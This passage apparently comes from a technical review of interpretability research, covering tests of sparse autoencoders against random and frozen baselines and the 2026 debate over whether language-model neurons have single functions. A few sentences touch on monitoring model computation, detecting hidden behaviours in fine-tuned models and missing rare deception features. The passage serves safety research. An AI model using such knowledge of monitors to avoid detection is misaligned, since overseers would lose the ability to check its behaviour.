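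Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use a *concept separability score*. For each neuron or SAE feature, they estimate how its values are distributed on texts about each of $k$ concepts. With $f_i$ for the distribution on concept $i$, $M$ for the average of these distributions and $H$ for entropy, the score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

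The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

| Dataset | Model's own neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
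| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Higher separability correlated with more precise removal of a concept (0.77). That correlation covers both SAEs and the models' own neurons, so it may partly reflect the difference between the two groups.

A neuron can score 1 without having a single meaning, because the score measures how separable its values are across concepts. For example, a neuron whose value was always near 2 on sport, 5 on business and 8 on science would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, and suggest that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic. They also assign a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all fall under one concept, which favours rare features. A feature active on just two random articles from four equally common topics would have a one in four chance of scoring 1. Comparing the SAEs with a random dictionary of the same sparsity would show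 how much of their advantage comes from rarity.

The studies used three corpora for the first score and five for the second. Each corpus has its own concepts, and the main results score a concept only on the corpus that defines it. These results therefore show that the advantage of one kind of SAE over another, or over neurons, repeats across corpora, but they don't test whether a particular feature keeps its meaning outside the corpus on which it was scored.

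Filus and Pokuciński's alternative needs no labels. It checks whether the inputs that activate a feature also share other active features. In tests on image models, it mostly agreed with an earlier score based on how similar the images are. The earlier score depends on a separate model to measure similarity, and changing that model changed the result considerably.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with three kinds that could learn only in part:

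- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- *Nearly frozen decoder*: the decoder directions start random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns as usual.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only the thresholds for being active and the decoder.

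According to the paper's abstract, these baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline figures for interpretability and editing come from the nearly frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the fully frozen decoder. The main text gives the baseline interpretability figure as 0.88. The table shows averages over three training runs in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for SAEs with about 74,000 features, 160 of them active per token.

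| | Trained | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random features and then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half the passages did, and the other half were chosen at random, so the test can easily miss a label that is too broad. Probing measures how well the best one or five features identify a concept such as the language or topic of a text. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

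The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In Gemma, the fully frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

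In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the random dictionaries at reconstruction in all 30, at one-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But the gaps are small enough that we can conclude little from a good score alone. Judged only by its interpretability score, the nearly frozen decoder would have passed for an ordinary SAE.

### How random is nearly random?

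The nearly frozen baseline has room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$ that training can choose freely. If $u$ points along a concept, $d$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning.

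Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept lying within reach of any of the 74,000 nearly frozen directions is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a feature pointing exactly along the concept, but a feature could still have a large component along it, which may be enough for an edit to work. When they tightened the limit to a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

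They included this baseline because ordinary training looked similar at first. After 5% of the training steps, an SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. They suggest that an SAE can reconstruct well by selecting well among random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these two tests. It did worse, with roughly 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability, while trained features averaged 0.90. It still scored 0.64 on probing. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance, and the probing test selects the best. Random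 directions in BERT had produced coherent lists of sentences in much the same way.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers need data with known features to test whether SAEs recover the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each data point by adding together about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

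When some planted features were much more common than others, as is probably true of concepts in text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK, which keeps exactly the $k$ largest values on every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about two thirds of the variance.

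Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which helps explain how reconstruction can look good while recovery is poor. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can leave out the rest and still reconstruct well, but the missing features could include a rare concept that a researcher is looking for, such as a particular kind of deception.

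Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better result to its strict limit, which leaves less freedom to find other solutions. But on real activations, the frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained one, so Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. This conclusion doesn't follow, because if the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them in Gemma.

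The artificial data may mislead in other ways. Its planted features occur independently, whereas real concepts often occur together. The researchers argue that adding correlations would only make the task harder. But their data is already very crowded, with 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so the active features together produce interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ along any other direction. An encoder that measured along the true directions would give about 40 absent features readings above 1, the usual value of a feature that is present. Nobody knows how crowded real activations are. TopK's 99.9% shows that the task is possible despite the interference, so crowding doesn't excuse the other designs' poorer results.

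They also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark with more realistic correlations. TopK again came closest to the planted features. With 20 active features, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction as on recovery, so reconstruction was a fair guide there to which SAE was better, though not to how good it was.

### A close match that is never active

Even a decoder direction that matches a known feature may not do what the match suggests. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to store 32 input quantities in eight dimensions. The network stored 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations and paired each of the 22 quantities with the SAE feature whose decoder direction matched it most closely. A similarity of 0.90 counted as recovery. To test each pair, Bal presented its quantity alone, set the matching SAE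 feature to zero, and measured how much that quantity fell in the output compared with the others.

In an SAE with 13 active features, this had no effect for 17 of the 22 pairs, because the SAE feature was never active when its quantity was present. The abstract says that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 threshold are inert in this way, but the 77% is 17 of all 22 pairs, and only one of those 17 had passed. In a better SAE, with four active features, all 22 pairs passed and two were inert.

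Bal later retrained both SAEs under fixed settings. The better SAE gave the same counts, but in the other, 18 quantities now passed the threshold, up from about 11% in the original runs, and three of those were inert. Inert matches still appeared after retraining, but their rate evidently depends a lot on the training run.

The first version of the steering test also contained an error. Bal had ignored the sign of the similarity when pairing, since a direction and its opposite describe the same line. But the test always pushed the SAE feature upwards. If the feature was matched to the opposite direction, this drove the quantity below zero, the network's ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. A test on a case with a known answer exposed the mistake, and Bal changed the code to require a sign for every steering test.

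After the sign was corrected, the inert matches could be traced to quantities that the network had stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. One SAE feature matched both members of such a pair, with similarities of about 1 and −1. SAE values can't be negative, so the feature was active for the first member but never for the second. Pushing the feature downwards still raised the second member's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A monitor based on this feature would miss the second quantity, but steering with it would work well.

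Bal interprets this as a property of superposition that better training can't remove. The matching rule could also be responsible. To reconstruct the second quantity when it occurs alone, the SAE would need another feature that points in that quantity's direction. A rule that ignores signs would miss that feature if the one pointing the opposite way fitted slightly better. Allowing only positive matches would show whether the rule is responsible.

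On a public SAE for GPT-2, Bal compared 83 concepts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the matching feature for one of them was never active, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

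The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model. The gap between them was clearer in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in their one-layer model. The label scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

That last result suggests why a random model can have interpretable features. The model normally gives a word the same starting vector every time, and random layers preserve much of this regularity. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "serendipity". The label "the word serendipity" is correct, but it doesn't show that training taught the model anything. Heap and colleagues found some evidence of training's effect by measuring how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers,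 while in the random ones they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are a harder problem.

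One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accept the random-transformer results but think the labelling method partly explains them. If so, the scores would be a poor test, and the results would be only weak evidence about the features themselves.

Likewise, a test that gives trained SAEs and frozen baselines the same score is a bad test, but the trained SAEs may still be good. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. Other tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE's trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. On matching tasks in areas such as formal mathematics and cross-lingual vocabulary, the trained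 SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers had decided in advance that if the random encoder came close in at least half of the main tasks, they would credit their method's success to its weighting of rare features.

### Controls that would catch these failures

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with a *null model*, a version of the system that lacks whatever the finding is supposed to be about. Different null models catch different mistakes:

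| What the researcher changes | What the comparison would catch |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the model's weights | A label that describes the text, not anything the model learned |
| Randomise one layer | Information that the layer only passes on from earlier ones |
| Use a partly trained model | A feature that appears before the model has the ability it supposedly explains |
| Randomise the SAE's encoder | A score that any large set of sparse features would reach |
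| Randomise the SAE's decoder | An editing or reconstruction score that needs no learned directions |

Korznikov and colleagues suggest training their three baselines alongside every new SAE design, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test. Several seeds matter because individual features often do not reappear when researchers retrain an SAE.

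A bad test can also fail good features, and random baselines won't reveal that. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks for this using artificial data with known features. It tests the benchmarks on SAEs with random weights, on one with its decoder directions shuffled among its features, and on a perfect SAE built from the true features. If the perfect SAE doesn't score near the top, the benchmark is at fault.

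*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a null model is only a minimal requirement. A feature might clearly depend on training and still have the wrong label. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which rival explanations they are testing against and how uncertain the result is. For example, a supposed reasoning feature might instead respond to cue words, and a comparison with random weights would not test for that. Stating the claim precisely also helps researchers notice when they have claimed that the model uses a feature but have shown only an association. The hardest problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The paper suggests allowing a narrower range of explanations or testing more specific edits.

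Staged protocols put such checks in order. The easiest check is to confirm, before any edit, that the feature is active on texts containing the concept. This check is also needed for absorbed features, and it would have identified every inert match in Bal's toy network.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes five stages: write down the hypothesis and what would count against it, find candidate features, test them with edits, repeat the tests on new kinds of text, and measure the error rates of any monitor built on them. Writing down the hypothesis first guards against changing the label to suit the results. The edits are meant to catch features that track a concept without affecting the output, and the repeat tests catch effects that hold only on the original prompts.

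Munigety tried the protocol on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using SAE features that were each strongly selective for one name. Setting a feature to zero lowered the right name's lead by 0.7, from an average of about 3.7. But with fifteen of these features set to zero together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). On reworded prompts and new names, the features' activity often stayed much the same while their effect on the answer shrank, which a test of activity alone would have missed. The model may still use the fifteen features even though it can do the task without them, because other parts of the model may be redundant with them. Failing a test of necessity at the third stage therefore shouldn't rule a feature out.

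## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons have single functions

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John", whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the Gospel writer John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this neuron to argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had already described when each neuron in this model is active. By automated metrics, their descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, but the one for this neuron doesn't mention John.

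Does the neuron have one function or two? The answer depends on what we count:

- By what activates it, it has at least two. Questions about security software and about the New Testament have little in common. *NeuronScope* (2026) counts in this way. It treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups and writes a separate explanation for each group.
- By what it writes, it has one, since it adds "John" both times.
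- By the computation it performs, it could have either. If the same earlier signal, something like "the answer is John", activates the neuron in both cases, there is one computation. If neurons about software activate it in one case and neurons about the Bible in the other, there are two, and they happen to end in the same word.

### A neuron with a gate

GPT-2's neurons each take one weighted sum of their inputs and apply a nonlinearity to it. Many newer models, including Llama, use *gated* neurons, which take two. Let $x$ be the vector that the MLP receives. The neuron has a gate vector $g$, a second input vector $u$ (called "up") and an output vector $w$. Its activation is

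$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream. SiLU is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $t$ is large and negative, so the first factor works like a gate that is open or nearly shut.

| $g^\top x$ | SiLU | $u^\top x$ | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
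| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 | $5.7\,w$ |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | $-5.7\,w$ |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 | very little |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 | very little |

A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its *poles*. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$, the direction associated with "John".

The vector $w$ is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every input. The input determines only how much of $w$ the neuron adds, and with which sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

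### Reading the output with the J-lens

The numbers in $w$ mean nothing to a reader. Bricken and colleagues translated a feature's direction into words by multiplying it by the model's output weights, which works in a one-layer model. In a deeper model, later layers may transform the vector first. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces, corrects for this. For each layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

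$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at token $t$ shifts the final layer's vector at that token or a later one. The average is over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. To read an activation $h$, one computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big),$$

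where $W_U$ holds the output weights, and looks at the top of the list. These are the words that $h$ makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. To read a neuron, one puts $w$ or $-w$ in place of $h$.

The lens can show words that the model never writes. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

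In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of this noise to token positions whose gradients distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.

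Two other limits matter more for the John neuron. The lens reads single tokens, so it gives "John" for both the software and the evangelist and cannot distinguish a shared concept from a shared name. It also averages over contexts, giving a vector one list of words at a given layer even if the model uses the vector differently in different places. The lens therefore makes a neuron's output look more unified than it is.

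### The case for neurons

The argument became prominent in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the GPT-4 labelling study at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, which came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. He blames ordinary flaws in the architecture and weak tools, rather than superposition, the usual explanation. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

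Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the poles did one main job, though many had minor offshoots close to it. Around 7% had two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% were unexplained. The GPT-4 study had found 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures measure different things, because the newer one counts poles instead of neurons and comes from a different model and a different kind of judgement.

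The offshoots are central to the argument. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization*. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see one function that had spread to related triggers, even though the finished neuron might look polysemantic. This is plausible, but a clever enough story could connect almost any list of triggers, so the idea needs predictions that could fail. Following neurons through training, as Cammarata did, is a better test than looking for a connection between their triggers afterwards.

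Some triggers look unrelated only because the tool examines the preceding text and not the text that follows. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several other functions, but it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The John neuron could be similar. Its two triggers have little in common in subject matter, but in both cases the next word is likely to be "John".

### Modes

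In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

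They then counted each neuron's functions by computation. For a strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the neuron's output, and they called the result a *subcircuit*. They grouped similar subcircuits into *modes*. A mode is a way the neuron takes part in the model's computation, so two very different texts can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for an overwhelming share of the causal effect. The rest had a few modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

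Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing strong activations with values simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that they could have restored.
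- Text that a model wrote from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because the text is new. But that test can't reveal a trigger that the description omits, since the writer is trying to follow the description. The 95% is also weak evidence that a description is precise, because against random text the label "American states" might do almost as well for the Colorado neuron as "Colorado". The simulation test, like the similar one in the GPT-4 study, doesn't check what a description says about the neuron's output.

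### Switching neurons off and moving their outputs

Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, published their two posts on November 23. The first post addresses three objections to neurons: that they are active on unrelated inputs, that the code for a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They use the J-lens to examine what neurons write, and test their readings by editing the model.

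Against the first objection, they estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This wouldn't count a neuron that added "John" when its activation had one sign and something unrelated when it had the other, because the activation can't have both signs at the same time. It also wouldn't count a neuron with a hundred unrelated triggers, provided that the neuron added only one concept.

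The second objection was that each layer uses its own code. If so, a vector that means "John" in one layer should mean something else, or nothing, in another. To test this, researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This helps anyone reading a model neuron by neuron, because they can compare outputs from different layers using one vocabulary.

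They largely accept the third objection. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and this redundancy makes tests that suppress a single neuron unreliable. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. The redundancy also means that the John neuron could contribute to an answer without being necessary for it.

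In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons as tools, choosing them by both their triggers and their outputs. The chosen neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These uses require some of a neuron's effects to be predictable, but they don't require the neuron to have exactly one function.

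### Three different percentages

The three results are easy to merge into one claim that neurons are almost all monosemantic. They count different things.

| Source | What it counts | What makes two functions different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Poles of neurons | Whether the jobs are related | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | How other neurons drive and use them | Most have one mode or one dominant mode |
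| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron writing | Whether the concepts written are related | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer |

Counting by poles is more lenient than counting by whole neurons. Suppose a neuron writes "John" when negative and helps to close brackets when positive. Each pole has one function, so the neuron adds two successes to the first row, even though the neuron as a whole has two unrelated functions.

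Cammarata calls the 90% figure a rough pointer and says it varies with the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer and what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and his associates. Cammarata included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and considers why things share a neuron more important than the score. Tigges and colleagues likewise say that whether a neuron is called monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

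*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how far such judgements can diverge. It examined one MLP layer and found 27 neurons that a person could read individually, under 1% of the layer, and classed about 3,040 as entangled. However, it studied a different model and applied a stricter standard.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Five days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, a pseudonymous group called inneratom-ai (2026) published the most detailed empirical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

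In all four families of *dense* models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for one token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
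| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together and keeps the strongest.

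These results are evidence against the idea that models become easier to read as they grow, at least for someone who wants to follow every neuron behind one prediction. They don't show that each neuron has several functions, because a model could keep 286,000 neurons active and use each for a single purpose. The comparison also sets a slightly stricter threshold for large models, because a 2.9% rise from a lower loss is smaller in absolute terms.

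The group also found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. It plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

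A small rise in average loss can also come from large damage on a few tokens. Suppose the loss is 2.0 and rises by 2.9%, or 0.058 per token. If the whole rise came from one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9, making the correct token about 18 times less probable. Those could be the tokens where the model is doing something unusual. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe using double-negative activations, the small positive values in the last row of the gate table, to restore reasoning after the cut.

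### Would a readable neuron explain anything difficult?

testingthewaters objects that everything depends on which texts Goodfire used, and asks for unusual ones. The post also proposes a simple standard: an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell us more than reading the prompt does. By that standard the John neuron is not yet impressive, because anyone who reads a question about the fourth Gospel can guess that "John" is coming. Neither this post nor the one by inneratom-ai has drawn a comment, so there is no direct reply to report.

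Others doubt that interpretable units would be enough to make the whole model interpretable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hold, contrary to Cammarata, that neurons contribute to several features in ways that depend on context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every unit were perfectly interpretable. All the units communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are units, so one unit's output vector will overlap with another's input vector by accident. Two units that are never active together can therefore have a large but meaningless weight between them.

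In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes the middle position that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably take too many resources, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons and Turner and colleagues about the connections.

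A single output vector may also have more than one effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, and a neuron's natural output may never do so. But a neuron writes its vector at many strengths, and the J-lens measures only the effect of small changes, so a clean readout does not guarantee that the neuron has the same effect at every strength.

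Some large laboratories have changed their aims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring what models compute but don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Neither decision is evidence about neurons. Lindsey considers the new work urgent because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and researchers increasingly need to investigate real incidents.

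### Testing triggers and outputs on each corpus

A neuron's output vector is the same on every corpus because it is stored in the weights, and so is an SAE feature's decoder direction. Finding the same vector on Wikipedia and on novels is therefore no evidence of a stable meaning. The triggers can still vary, as the lists for neuron 221 in BERT did. (That "neuron" was a coordinate of a layer's output, not an MLP neuron. Even such coordinates may not be arbitrary, though, since *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes similar patterns of tuning along them in independently trained models.)

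The John neuron would look like a "Gospels" neuron in a corpus of sermons and a "password tools" neuron in a corpus of security manuals. The label "John comes next" fits both and also predicts when the neuron will be active in other contexts. To test it, a researcher could collect places in each corpus where the next word is "John", including mentions of the singer John Lennon and the tractor maker John Deere, and count how often the neuron is strongly negative there and in text where "John" does not come next. If the neuron were inactive before "John Lennon", the label would still describe what the neuron writes, but it would not correctly predict when the neuron is active.

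The neuron's output needs a separate test. The J-lens matrix is an average over a corpus, so one can recompute it separately on sermons and manuals and check whether "John" stays at the top of the list for $-w$. Suppressing the neuron on natural examples from each corpus would show whether "John" becomes less probable in both. If it becomes less probable in only one corpus, other neurons may be promoting the word in the other.

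The result of counting by modes still depends on the corpus. Suppose a rare mode accounts for 2% of a neuron's total effect on general text. If its triggers are 100 times as common in another corpus and nothing else changes, its share becomes $200/(98+200)$, or 67%. Most of the Colorado neuron's effect on weather reports could therefore come from its tornado mode, even though the model's weights are the same.
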